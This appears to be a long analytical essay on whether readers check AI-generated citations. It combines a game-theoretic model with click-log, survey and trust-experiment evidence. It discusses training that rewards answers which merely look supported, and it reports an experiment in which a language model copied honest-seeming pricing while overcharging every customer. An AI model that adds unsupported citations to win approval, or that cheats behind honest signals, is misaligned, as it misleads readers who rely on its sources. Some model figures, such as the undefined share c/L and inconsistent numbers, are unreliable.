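In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) derives the same range for readers of research papers, who ignore authors with poor reputations, check those with middling ones and trust those with good ones. Kuhle's model treats each author's reliability as fixed, but an AI provider can change how much effort it puts into supporting its answers, so a model of AI citations also needs to include the provider as a player.

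Suppose that real support costs the provider *k* per answer. The provider earns *a* when a reader accepts an answer and loses *P* when a check exposes an unsupported one. If readers check a share *q* of answers and trust the rest, a supported answer earns the provider *a* − *k*, and an unsupported one earns (1 − *q*)*a* − *qP* on average. The two are equal when

*q* = *k*/(*a* + *P*)

In the equilibrium where readers still use the answers, both sides mix. The provider leaves a share *s* = *c*/*L* of answers unsupported, which makes trusting and checking equally good for readers, and readers check a share *k*/(*a* + *P*). If readers checked more often, the provider would support every answer and they would have no reason to check, but if they checked less often, it would support none and they would have no reason to trust.

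With *k* = 1, *a* = 5 and *P* = 5, 10 percent of answers are unsupported, and readers check 10 percent of all answers. Readers gain 7 per answer on average, compared with 10 if they could safely trust every answer. The provider earns 4, the same as if it supported every answer, so it gains nothing from the readers' loss.

Trust can also collapse altogether. If readers expect every answer to be unsupported, they ignore them all, and the provider has no reason to pay for support that nobody will use. When checking costs more than 6.7, this is the only equilibrium. (At lower costs there is also an equilibrium in which readers split between checking and ignoring, but the provider loses money in it and would do better to offer no answers.)

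### Why larger penalties may not help

The table shows what happens when one number changes and the rest stay the same.

| Change | Unsupported share | Checking rate | Reader's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 7 |
| Penalty rises from 5 to 45 | 10% | 2% | 7 |
| Real support costs 0.5 instead of 1 | 10% | 5% | 7 |
| Checking costs 0.5 instead of 2 | 2.5% | 10% | 9.25 |
| Checking costs 6 instead of 2 | 30% | 10% | 1 |
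| A check catches only half of unsupported answers | 20% | 20% | 4 |

A ninefold penalty does not change the share of unsupported answers. When the penalty rises, the provider at first supports more answers because skipping support has become too risky. But once fewer than 10 percent of answers are unsupported, readers save less than 2 by checking, so they stop, and skipping support becomes profitable again. This settles when readers check 2 percent of answers and 10 percent are unsupported, as before. Readers check less but are no better off, because trusting and checking are equally good for them at both penalty levels.

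If the cost of checking fell to 0.5, readers would check every answer if more than 2.5 percent were unsupported, so the provider could not go above that share. The checking rate would stay at 10 percent because it depends only on the provider's costs and rewards.

This differs from models of lying costs, where a severe penalty can make up for rare checks because the chance of a check is fixed. Here, readers stop checking when it is no longer worthwhile. If an organization committed to auditing 3 percent of answers regardless of what it found, a penalty of 45 would make every unsupported answer unprofitable. Larger penalties therefore work better when someone has a duty to check than when each reader decides whether to check.

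Unreliable checks can still be useful if they are cheap. If a check catches a share *h* of unsupported answers and never rejects a good one, the unsupported share in equilibrium is *c*/(*hL*). If an AI tool costs the reader 0.2 per check and catches half of the unsupported answers, their share falls to 2 percent, compared with 10 percent when readers make perfect checks at a cost of 2. This assumes that the tool's misses are random. If the provider could learn which unsupported citations the tool misses, it could concentrate on those.

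A second AI system may also make the same mistakes as the first. Kuhle cites a 2025 comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, where two models on one leaderboard agreed 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe an equilibrium for repairs that resembles the checking game, in which experts sometimes overcharge and customers sometimes pay for a second opinion. The second mechanic in that model wants the customer's business and makes an independent diagnosis, which is worth more than a second opinion from an AI system that shares the first one's errors.

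### Attention and responsibility

So far the cost of checking has been fixed, but each check uses up some of a reader's limited time. In Kuhle's model, a lower cost of writing produces more papers for the same number of readers, which raises the cost of giving attention to any one paper. As the cost of writing approaches zero, so does the share of papers that readers verify, and they use a paper only if the author's reputation is good enough to trust without checking. With the gains and losses above, they would use sources that are right more than two thirds of the time and ignore the rest.

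The same could happen within a single AI answer. A reader with half an hour for a report containing a hundred citations has 18 seconds for each. A longer reference list gives readers more to check but no more time, so it could reduce the share they check. In Kuhle's model, however, readers check a wider range of authors if AI reduces the attention needed for a check proportionally faster than it reduces the effort of writing.

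Readers also differ in how much they lose when an answer is wrong. A consultant who passes on an unsupported claim may lose less than the client who acts on it. Suppose the total loss is still 20 but the person who could check bears only 8 of it. With *c* = 2, the equilibrium unsupported share rises from 10 to 25 percent.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies this kind of mismatch between workers and employers. A worker chooses how often to delegate a task to AI and how carefully to verify the result, and redoes the task after finding an error. More careful verification finds more errors, but with diminishing returns. For any given level of verification, each additional delegated task helps or hurts the worker by the same amount, so the worker normally does best by delegating everything or nothing.

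A very small difference in skill at spotting errors can lead one worker to do all tasks by hand and another to delegate them all. Some workers delegate without verifying because verification takes them more effort than it saves. This can be rational for the worker but bad for an employer who loses more from mistakes than the worker does. Better AI can also hurt the employer if it leads workers to delegate tasks they would have done more reliably themselves. Workers can make these choices without overestimating the AI, so a low checking rate alone is not evidence that readers are naive.

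### When readers do not know the unsupported share

The equilibrium assumes that readers know how many answers are unsupported, but in practice they may have only an impression of how reliable a system is. With the original numbers, a reader who believes that 5 percent of answers are unsupported never checks, because a check costs 2 and appears to save only 1. If all readers believe this, the provider can leave every answer unsupported, and readers will still trust the answers, losing 20 on each.

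They would correct this belief only if they noticed the losses or checked for some other reason. A few checks may not be enough. If 10 percent of answers are unsupported, a reader who checks ten at random has about a 35 percent chance of finding nothing wrong, and one who checks twenty still has about a 12 percent chance.

Huang and colleagues find that their main results still hold when workers have mistaken beliefs about AI. Overconfidence in AI makes the problem of unchecked work worse, but even careful readers with accurate beliefs may leave most citations unchecked.

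### When one reader's check helps others

One reader's check can protect other readers. Suppose a hundred readers receive the same report, and anyone who finds it unsupported tells the rest before they rely on it. One check costing 2 can then prevent losses of 2,000. For the group, checking is worthwhile if the chance that the report is unsupported exceeds 0.1 percent.

Each reader still counts only their own loss of 20 and would prefer that somebody else check, so the equilibrium unsupported share stays at about 10 percent. The provider now stands to lose a hundred acceptances, worth 500 in income, so a 0.2 percent chance that somebody checks is enough to make skipping support no better than providing it. If the readers instead split the cost of a checker who acted for all of them, the unsupported share would fall to 0.1 percent. In this example, almost all of the potential benefit of sharing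 checks is lost unless somebody organizes it.

Most chatbot answers go to one person, so a reader who finds a bad citation has no other readers of that answer to warn. The finding could still help others judge how reliable the system is, or lead the developer to fix it. Annotators' choices can affect how a system answers millions of later questions, but if developers pay them only per comparison, they have little reason to consider the people who ask those questions.

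### When training does the choosing

Training favours whichever answers score higher. In the game, it therefore makes unsupported answers more common when the checking rate is below *k*/(*a* + *P*), and less common when the rate is above that.

The share of unsupported answers may not settle at the equilibrium, because training and readers both respond with a delay. The share could rise while checking is rare, until enough readers notice and start checking. Later rounds of training would then favour better support, readers would check less, and the share could rise again. If a developer retrains every few months, the share might swing around 10 percent instead of staying there.

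Training responds only to checks that affect the score. If the score comes from annotators who never check citations, the checking rate in training is zero, even if many ordinary readers check carefully.

The cost *k* also has a different meaning in training. If a developer doesn't penalize a model for opening more pages, and support neither gains nor loses approval, *k* is zero. If there is also no checking, supported and unsupported answers score equally, and training favours neither. This agrees with the experiment by Khan and Bhuyan, in which rewards for correct answers left citing behaviour about the same. But *k* can be positive even when computing is free, because an annotator may prefer a firm figure to an honest account of mixed findings, and the honest answer then loses approval.

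### People in a credence-goods market

Dulleck and colleagues tested how people behave in such markets by having 936 undergraduates trade for 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four customers. Each customer was equally likely to have a major or a minor problem. A successful treatment was worth 10, the two treatments cost the seller 2 and 6, and anyone who didn't trade received 1.6. In some markets the rules imposed liability, verifiability or both. The theory predicted that either rule would make the market fully efficient, and that with neither there would be no trade.

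| | Neither | Verifiability only | Liability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Share of possible gains achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Major problems undertreated | 53% | 60% | none possible | none possible |

Liability had a large effect, but verifiability had no significant effect. Verifiability was supposed to lead sellers to choose prices that gave them no reason to cheat, but about 95 percent of the price pairs they posted made the cheap treatment more profitable. Dulleck and colleagues concluded that asking a mechanic for the old parts could not be an effective remedy, reversing advice from the 2006 article.

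A working link gives readers a weak form of verifiability, since it shows which source the system attached. The experiment suggests that such evidence may do little by itself to improve what sellers provide. It didn't test whether checking a source helps, because customers could not pay to test a treatment before accepting it. Liability was also perfect because sellers had no way to undertreat, whereas outside the laboratory somebody has to prove that undertreatment occurred.

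In the markets without liability, customers earned about 1 per round, less than the 1.6 they would have received by staying out. They therefore traded more than was good for them, which the checking game does not allow for. They did learn from bad experiences, trading in 32 percent of the rounds that followed undertreatment, compared with 57 percent after a treatment that worked. But customers with minor problems could not discover that a seller would have undertreated a major one.

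Reputation helped sellers more than customers. When neither safeguard applied, letting customers recognize sellers they had dealt with before raised trade from 45 to 63 percent but did not reduce undertreatment. Each customer knew only how a seller had treated them personally, and Dulleck and colleagues left open whether sharing everyone's experiences would have worked better. Competition lowered prices and increased trade but did not reduce cheating overall either.

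With neither safeguard, 27 percent of sellers gave the right treatment in every round, although they could have earned more by cheating.

### Language models in the same market

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) ran single-round versions of this market with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. When the model played both the experts and the customers, every customer approached an expert if liability applied, and none did otherwise. The distrust was mostly justified, since experts with no stated goal often cheated when they could, and experts told to maximize their own payoff almost always did. Experts told to maximize the total payoff gave the right treatment, but customers still stayed away because they could not see those instructions.

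Human customers were more willing to risk approaching an expert. With no safeguards, 66 percent approached a human expert, while between 44 and 50 percent approached an AI one, depending on what data the model had received. Under liability, about 78 percent approached the expert, whether it was human or AI. People's greater trust in human experts was reasonable here, because only 15 to 20 percent of the human experts overcharged, while the AI, instructed to pursue its own side's earnings, overcharged every time.

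One version of the AI expert received records of 300 customers' choices in human markets. Under verifiability, it copied the human habit of setting prices that yield the same profit on either treatment. Customers had reason to take these prices as a sign of honesty, and 67 percent approached it, about as many as approached human experts. It still gave every customer the cheap treatment. The model had copied the pricing from the human examples without the honest conduct that went with it. A system could similarly learn from approved answers to add citations without learning to support its claims. The comparison is limited because Erlei placed the examples in the model's instructions instead of training it on them, and told it to care only about the expert's payoff.

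Erlei also let human experts hand their decisions to an AI and choose its goal. Many chose to maximize the total payoff instead of their own. When customers could see the chosen goal, these experts attracted most of the business, and the market did better than one with only human experts. The improvement disappeared when customers couldn't see the goal. For cited answers, the equivalent would be to tell readers what a system's training rewards. Erlei suggests that such disclosures may need regulation to be credible.

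## Click records and surveys: how often readers open the sources

The checking game shows what readers would do if they correctly weighed the effort of checking against the losses from unchecked errors. Researchers measure what readers actually do by recording which links they open or by asking them in surveys. People say they open far more links than the records show.

### Wikipedia before AI answers

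Readers seldom opened sources even when people wrote the text. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, logged how readers of the English Wikipedia used references over four weeks in March and April 2019, excluding anyone who edited articles. Readers clicked a reference in 0.29 percent of page views (0.56 percent on desktop computers and 0.13 percent on phones). In 1.4 percent of page views, they held the mouse over a footnote marker long enough to see the reference without opening it. Of the 24 million different web addresses cited in Wikipedia's articles, 93 percent received no clicks.

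Piccardi and colleagues conclude that readers mostly follow references when the article lacks what they came for, so many of the clicks were probably not attempts to check a claim. Readers clicked references in 0.27 percent of visits to long articles and 0.68 percent of visits to comparable short ones, even though long articles contain more claims to verify. Clicking also fell when an article grew substantially between October 2018 and April 2019. If the same is true of AI answers, fewer people will open the sources when the answer is fuller.

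Wikipedia can tolerate a low click rate because its readers share the same pages. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on Wikipedia's readers, reports more than 14 million reference clicks in a month. Anyone who finds a bad reference can remove it for everybody else, which a reader of a private chatbot answer cannot do.

### Records from Google's AI summaries

In 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries with links to sources, at the top of many search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the browsing records of 900 US adults who let an app track them in March 2025. Of their 68,879 different Google searches, 18 percent produced a summary. On pages with a summary, they clicked a link inside it in 1 percent of visits and an ordinary search result in 8 percent. On pages without one, they clicked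 an ordinary result in 15 percent of visits.

The 1 percent figure is approximate. Pew inferred clicks by comparing the next address each person visited with search results it collected in April, when some summaries had already changed. It counted only the first three cited links, so it missed clicks on any others. It may also have counted too many clicks, because it credited a click to the summary if the link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results.

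People also ask different things when they get a summary, which might explain why they click less. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the Pew data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. The difference in clicks on ordinary results remained after they accounted for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits, but they could not say that the summaries caused it. Google has long denied that its summaries take visitors from websites, as Thubron reported in *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*.

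A newer study settles the question of cause, at least for desktop users. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had 1,065 people in the United States install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed the AI summaries and the blank space they left, and hardly anybody noticed. Another group had all its searches redirected to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like search.

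| | Summary shown | Summary hidden | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered a summary** | | | |
| Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 | – |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% | – |
| **All searches** | | | |
| Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Searches with no such click | 60% | 50% | 70% |

When a search did not trigger a summary, the first two groups clicked about equally often, as we would expect if the summaries caused the difference in clicks.

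In both studies, people clicked much less when there was a summary, but the overall click rates differed. In the experiment, 28 percent of searches with a summary led to an outside site, about three times the share in Pew's records. The ratio was similar for searches without a summary. Pew's panel included phones, and its method counted only the next page visited, so it may have missed clicks that the experiment's extension recorded.

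In a later article on the experiment, Agarwal and Sen add that citations inside the summaries produced about 8 percent of all clicks. That is about 3 clicks per hundred searches with a summary if they count only clicks on pages with a summary, and closer to 10 if they also count clicks from searches without one. The lower figure would fit Pew's 1 percent fairly well, since Pew recorded about a third as many clicks of other kinds as the experiment did.

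The AI Mode figures are a reason not to apply any of these rates to chatbots. About 30 percent of AI Mode searches led to an outside site, even though total clicks were lower than in the other groups. AI Mode has no ordinary results page beneath the answer, so someone who only wants to reach their bank's website has to click a link that comes with the answer. Many members of the group also dropped out by removing the extension or finding ways around it, and Agarwal and Sen treat its results as exploratory.

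*The first-ever UX Study of Google's AI Overviews* is a smaller study from Growth Memo, a newsletter about search marketing. In March and April 2025, its team recorded the screens of 69 US adults as they thought aloud while doing eight Google searches each, six of which produced a summary. A citation in a summary was clicked by 19 percent of phone users and 7.4 percent of desktop users, which matches 8 of 42 people and 2 of 27. If each of these ten people clicked in only one of their six summaries, the rates per search with a summary would be 3.2 percent on phones and 1.2 percent on desktop computers, close to those in the larger studies.

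The same participants checked more often in other ways. In 38 percent of sessions with a summary, they opened a second ordinary result "to be sure". Elsewhere, the article reports that 18 percent of users opened a forum thread, a video or a second result to double-check, and it doesn't explain the difference. People paid to talk through their searches on camera may also be more careful than they are at home. One of the study's two sponsors sells links to companies that want to rank higher in searches, and the other sells help with being cited by AI systems. Both gain if companies believe search is changing quickly.

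### What people say they do

For its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025. Fifty-four percent recalled seeing an AI-generated search answer in the previous week. Of those, 33 percent said they always or often clicked through to the links, 37 percent said sometimes, and 28 percent said rarely or never.

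A year later, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reported that 4 percent of respondents across 27 countries and territories said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19 percent for search engines. But only 9 percent of respondents used chatbots for news. Among those who did, 42 percent said they always or often clicked through, Press Gazette reported. The marketing site PPC Land gave the 4 percent as a share of chatbot users, which is about a tenth of the rate those users reported.

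Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reported an Ipsos survey of a nationally representative UK sample. In it, 26 percent of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one of the media links in a response. The figure was 34 percent for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37 percent for AI Mode. The study was for the Association of Online Publishers, whose members lose income when readers don't click, and Reeves argues the publishers' case. Low figures help that case, but even these are far above the recorded click rates.

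Reeves also says that habitual use makes people less likely to click. About a quarter of those who used AI Mode monthly finished their search inside it, compared with almost 40 percent of daily users. The difference could equally mean that people who don't want to click find AI Mode more useful and so use it every day.

### Why the surveys run higher

A survey usually gives a share of people, while a log gives a share of visits. Suppose one person makes two searches in a month and clicks a source both times, and another makes 98 and never clicks. Half of these people always click, but only 2 percent of the 100 searches lead to a click.

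Pew's rate of 1 percent per search can also mean that a much larger share of people clicked at least once. About 520 people in its panel saw a summary during the month, and they averaged 24 different searches that produced one. If each of those searches had a 1 percent chance of leading to a click on a cited source, about one person in five would have clicked at least once. The real share was probably lower, since some people click much more than others, but many people could still truthfully say that they sometimes open the sources.

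This doesn't explain the whole gap. If the third of users who say they click "always or often" do so at least half the time, clicks should follow at least a sixth of AI answers. For the recorded rate to be 3 percent, this group could make no more than 6 percent of the searches, which seems too few. The gap would be much easier to explain if the true rate were 10 percent. The Reuters Institute describes its results as "broadly in line" with Pew's, which is true only in that most people in both studies did not click regularly.

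Some respondents probably misremember or give the answer that sounds responsible, and the Reuters Institute warns about both. Others may have been thinking of the ordinary search results below the summary. The Ipsos figures record what people say they would do, and saying that one would click takes no effort.

Surveys and click records also differ on who clicks. In the 2025 survey, 46 percent of people who trusted AI answers said they always or often clicked through, compared with 20 percent of those who distrusted them. The Reuters Institute suggests that people use the links to learn more, or that clicking leads to trust because the sources turn out to match the answers. But in the experiment, people who had said beforehand that they trusted AI-generated information made about 0.1 fewer outside clicks per search when they saw a summary. The experiment counted clicks anywhere on the page,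 so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives some reason to doubt that people trust AI answers because they have checked them.

### What a click rate cannot show

Readers who open a source may not be checking it. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 51 percent of people who clicked through from a chatbot said they wanted more detail, which was the most common reason. People who clicked through from chatbots were more likely to say they wanted to verify the news than those who clicked through from search engines or social media. Some clicks are therefore checks, but click logs don't show which ones. Agarwal and Sen's later article reports that people who clicked stayed on the outside site about as long whether or not they had seen a summary. If summaries had turned many clicks into quick checks of a single sentence, one might expect shorter visits.

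Click rates can also miss checks. A reader who doubts the figure for Marlow Bay's street lamps might search for the council's name and find the review that way. Pew would record this as another search, and the citation would get no click. Some people in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey described similar checks, especially for health and politics. But finding the same claim on another site shows only that the claim may be true, not that the cited source supports it, so the developer could keep producing unsupported citations without readers noticing.

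Readers can also sensibly skip checking when little is at stake, and many searches are about things like discount codes. Growth Memo's participants scrolled through an average of 52 percent of a summary for health questions and 34 percent when they wanted a promotional code, which suggests they paid more attention when more was at stake. A rate of 1 percent could therefore include frequent checks of important answers and almost none of trivial ones. None of these studies reports citation clicks separately for high-stakes questions, so they don't show whether readers check when it matters.

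But the rate per visit overstates the chance that a particular bad citation is caught. Most summaries in Pew's data cited at least three sources. If clicks were spread evenly over the three links Pew counted, readers would open each one in about a third of a percent of visits.

Low click rates therefore support the claim that ordinary readers seldom check, but they don't show how often paid annotators do.

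## Experiments on readers: does an irrelevant citation still raise trust?

In experiments, citations still raise readers' trust a little, even though readers could discount citations that hardly anyone checks. Irrelevant citations also seem to raise trust, but the evidence for this is weaker than two of the main papers suggest.

### Links from other people's questions

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice. ChatGPT wrote the answers, the researchers' software cut them to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each one from 1 to 10. Each participant saw either zero, one, or five citations with every answer. The software found the citations by searching Google for the finished answer, and showed them as bracketed numbers. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations,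 it replaced the links with ones found for earlier participants' questions.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so participants were not counting citations in the way Spence's model would require. Answers with citations also took slightly longer to appear, and the wait may have made them seem better researched.

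After adjusting for age, education, politics and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that random citations raised it by 0.27 points less, or about 0.13 points. The paper's abstract says that even random citations raised trust, but the researchers did not directly test the difference between random citations and no citations. Judging by the group sizes and the spread of the ratings, the standard error of that difference is at least 0.1, so the true difference could easily be zero.

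The study's design gives a better reason to expect random citations to raise trust as much as valid ones. The two looked identical until a participant held the mouse over the number to reveal the address, which participants did for only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (9.77 percent). For the rest, they had no way to tell that a citation was random. Participants who had already caught a bad citation might have become suspicious of later ones, but trust did not fall significantly in the answers that followed a check.

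Random citations are therefore unlikely to have lowered average trust by the full 0.27 points. If the whole loss came from the tenth of answers that participants checked, those answers would have had to lose about 2.7 points each, but checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers. Much of the gap was probably a chance difference between the 87 people who saw random citations and the 110 who saw valid ones. If so, the abstract is roughly right, and irrelevant citations raised trust about as much as relevant ones.

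Ding and colleagues also found that checked answers with random citations were trusted no more than answers without citations. This doesn't establish that checking removes the benefit of a bad citation, because the researchers counted a mouse hover as a check, and hovering shows a source's address but not whether the source supports the claim. Some hovers may also have been accidental, since 59 of the 101 people who saw five citation numbers hovered at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one.

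The other problem is that participants chose which answers to check. The researchers expected people to check the answers they trusted least, following the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. Checked answers did get lower ratings, but participants may have already doubted them or may have rated them lower because of what they saw when they checked. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to choose at random which participants open a source.

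### A wrong link in Google's answers

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with a preregistered analysis plan. In March and April 2024, 4,927 US adults each rated nine answers from Google's AI search to set queries on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines. One group of 785 saw the answers with reference links, and another of 814 saw the same text without them. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on seven-point scales, which the researchers averaged into a single trust score.

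Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12 points, both small effects. In another group, highlighting uncertain statements in colour lowered trust by 0.16 points.

The effect on trust was more than four standard errors from zero by the usual calculation, which treats each participant's nine ratings as independent. Li and Aral also reshuffled participants among the groups at random to see how often chance alone would produce such a large difference. This gave a p-value of 0.03, equivalent to roughly doubling the standard error. Ding and colleagues, whose participants each gave ten ratings, made no such correction. If their standard errors doubled too, the gain from valid citations would be barely significant and the loss from random ones would not be significant, which is another reason to think the loss was mostly chance.

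Li and Aral conclude that links increase trust even when they are wrong or invented. To test this, they replaced one link in three of the answers shown to each person in the links group. These three came from a set of seven answers, five with a broken link and two with a working but irrelevant one. Overall, the replacement changed trust by −0.02 points, which was not significant.

For broken links, this is fairly convincing, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to +0.01. The interval for irrelevant links is wider, from about −0.14 to +0.12, so an irrelevant link could have cancelled the whole benefit of having links. The researchers also left any other links in the answer unchanged, so the experiment tests whether people notice one bad link. It doesn't show how they would react to an answer in which every link was bad.

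Google's answer about government policy to fight inflation mistakenly included measures for fighting *deflation*, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The researchers left this answer out of the comparison between good and bad links because it had no valid version. But it was one of only three answers out of nine in which links significantly raised trust. People trusted a wrong answer more when it cited a source whose title hinted at the error. This is only one answer, but its unsupported citation came from a deployed system, so it is closer to the real problem than a link that researchers swapped in.

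### When participants have to answer the question

People may say they trust an answer without relying on it, so Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured whether participants were misled. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from an AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Half the responses included an explanation, and half included three links.

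Theta's links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. So when Theta gave a wrong answer, the linked pages usually didn't support it, and a participant who read them had a good chance of finding the right answer.

| | Answer only | With sources | With explanation | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67.2% | 73.4% | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78.2% | 68.2% | 82.8% | 76.9% |
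| Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.43 | 5.47 | 5.61 |
| Rating of the justification when Theta was right (1–7) | 2.58 | 4.45 | 5.52 | 5.99 |
| Rating of the justification when Theta was wrong (1–7) | 2.81 | 3.90 | 5.51 | 5.44 |

Sources made participants less likely to accept wrong answers, by 10 percentage points without an explanation and by 6 with one. Purely decorative sources would not have had this effect. However, participants still accepted about 70 to 75 percent of the wrong answers that came with sources, and they were more confident in their final answers than without sources.

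The ratings of justification are closer to the approval that developers use in training, and they only partly support the argument that approval encourages answers that look supported by evidence. When Theta gave an answer without an explanation, sources raised the rating by more than a point even if the answer was wrong. But chatbots usually explain their answers. With an explanation, sources raised the rating by about half a point when Theta was right and slightly lowered it when Theta was wrong. Training on these participants' ratings of explained answers would have rewarded citations mainly when the answer was correct.

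Participants opened a source in about 26 percent of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. In a separate study where 16 people thought aloud as they used ChatGPT, the rate was 64 percent, which suggests that people check more when someone is watching.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had sources but did not open them. Participants chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect who was more careful. Those who opened a source still got the wrong answer most of the time. If other readers are similar, click rates overstate how often people would discover an unsupported citation.

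These figures may exaggerate how easily errors mislead people. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, and participants found Theta's wrong answers more plausible than its right ones even without explanations or sources. However, the sources were better than many that readers will see. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or worthless links might make people more willing to accept wrong answers.

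*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar pattern for chatbots that analyse data. The citations in the study open a small window showing the steps and results behind a claim. In two online experiments, correct claims tended to seem more accurate with these citations than with no explanation, and incorrect claims less accurate. Incorrect claims also seemed less accurate with citations than with the code behind them, perhaps because the window was easier to understand. A citation may therefore work better when it leads straight to the relevant evidence rather than to a long document.

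### Making sources easier to inspect

Better displays might encourage checking by reducing the effort it takes. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, had 372 people use an AI system to research and write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the United States should provide universal health care. Participants saw sources in one of four ways:

- The *collapsible* design hid a list of sources behind a button.
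- The *hover-card* design showed a source's details when the participant held the mouse over its marker.
- The *footer* design listed all the sources below each answer.
- The *sidebar* design placed each source beside the sentence that cited it.

All four gave a title, a website name and a short extract, and participants could click through to the full page. The table gives averages per person for the whole session.

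| Design | Hovers over source cards | Hovers over citation markers | Times a source was opened to read | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible | 5.5 | 18.2 | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | 6.2 | 16.6 | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| Footer | 26.0 | 10.1 | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Sidebar | 33.1 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

Readers hovered over visible cards four to six times as often as over hidden ones. The gap is smaller when hovers over the markers are included, at about 41 hovers for sidebar users and 23 for hover-card users. A mouse is also more likely to cross a large card by accident.

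People opened the most sources with the design that hid them and the fewest with the hover card. A preview may satisfy people who would otherwise have clicked. That is enough to catch a plainly irrelevant link. In the Marlow Bay example, a preview would show that a citation about street lighting led to a report on burglary, but probably not that collisions had fallen on only one street out of twelve.

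The sidebar encouraged people to return to their sources while writing. When sidebar users paused their writing, they looked at a source next 52 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for users of the collapsible design. Hover-card users more often added a citation and went straight back to writing. Footer users added fewer citations after the fourth message, when earlier sources were further up the page.

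None of the designs significantly affected trust. He and Liu also had an automated judge score the essays for critical thinking. The sidebar was associated with better scores when the AI system provided many citations and worse scores when it provided few. For scores on combining sources, the estimated break-even point was roughly 22 citations. Participants saw about 26 on average, so the typical benefit was small. The experiment did not test whether any design helped people notice a false claim.

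Participants had watched a tutorial on the display and had to cite at least four sources, so they may have been looking for something to cite instead of checking the AI's claims. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) describes a similar experiment without the four-source rule, in which people clicked only 0.3 to 0.9 sources each in a whole session. The collapsible design again had the highest rate, and the hover card had the lowest. The two experiments differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that giving people a reason to use sources has more effect than changing how the sources look.

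The 2025 experiment had 394 participants and included a group that saw no sources. No design significantly raised the AI system's credibility over that group. This is only weak evidence against the findings that citations raise trust, because the analysis adjusted for how often people hovered and clicked, which the designs themselves affect, and its main estimates describe an answer with zero citations. In the same analysis, the sidebar moved participants further toward agreeing with the proposal they were researching. If that result holds up, a display meant to help readers scrutinize an answer can also make it more persuasive.

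*PaperTrail* (2026) tested a more ambitious interface for questions about academic papers, which breaks an answer into separate claims and matches each one to evidence. The 26 participants trusted the AI less with this interface than with an ordinary one, by a moderate 0.44 standard deviations, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest change, but it gives a reason not to assume that people who become more sceptical will act differently.

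Showing sources more prominently changes where people look, but so far there is little sign that it changes what they believe or how many errors they catch. The clearest improvement in behaviour came from Kim and colleagues' experiment, which added ordinary links to answers that had none. Most chatbots that search the web already provide such links.

### From a small effect to a training signal

The researchers assigned citations at random, so we can attribute the gains in trust to the citations, apart from complications such as the delay in Ding and colleagues' experiment. Trust rose by about 0.17 standard deviations in that experiment and 0.07 in Li and Aral's. If ratings vary as much as they did in these experiments, an answer with citations would be rated higher than an equally good answer without them about 55 percent of the time on the first estimate and 52 percent on the second.

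An individual reader would hardly notice such a small advantage, but a reward model could still learn it because it is trained on a great many choices. In the Bradley–Terry formula, winning 55 percent of comparisons corresponds to a lead of 0.20 points in the reward model's score, and winning 52 percent to a lead of 0.08. Tuning could then slightly favour citations in every answer where adding them didn't lower the score in some other way.

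The advantage may be larger when people see both kinds of answer. Each participant in those two experiments saw citations on every answer or on none, and may have taken that for granted. Kim and colleagues showed everyone both kinds. For correct answers with explanations, sources raised the rating of the justification by about a third of a standard deviation. That experiment used a different question and different answers, so the larger effect may have other causes. But annotators who compare two answers side by side are in a similar position to its participants.

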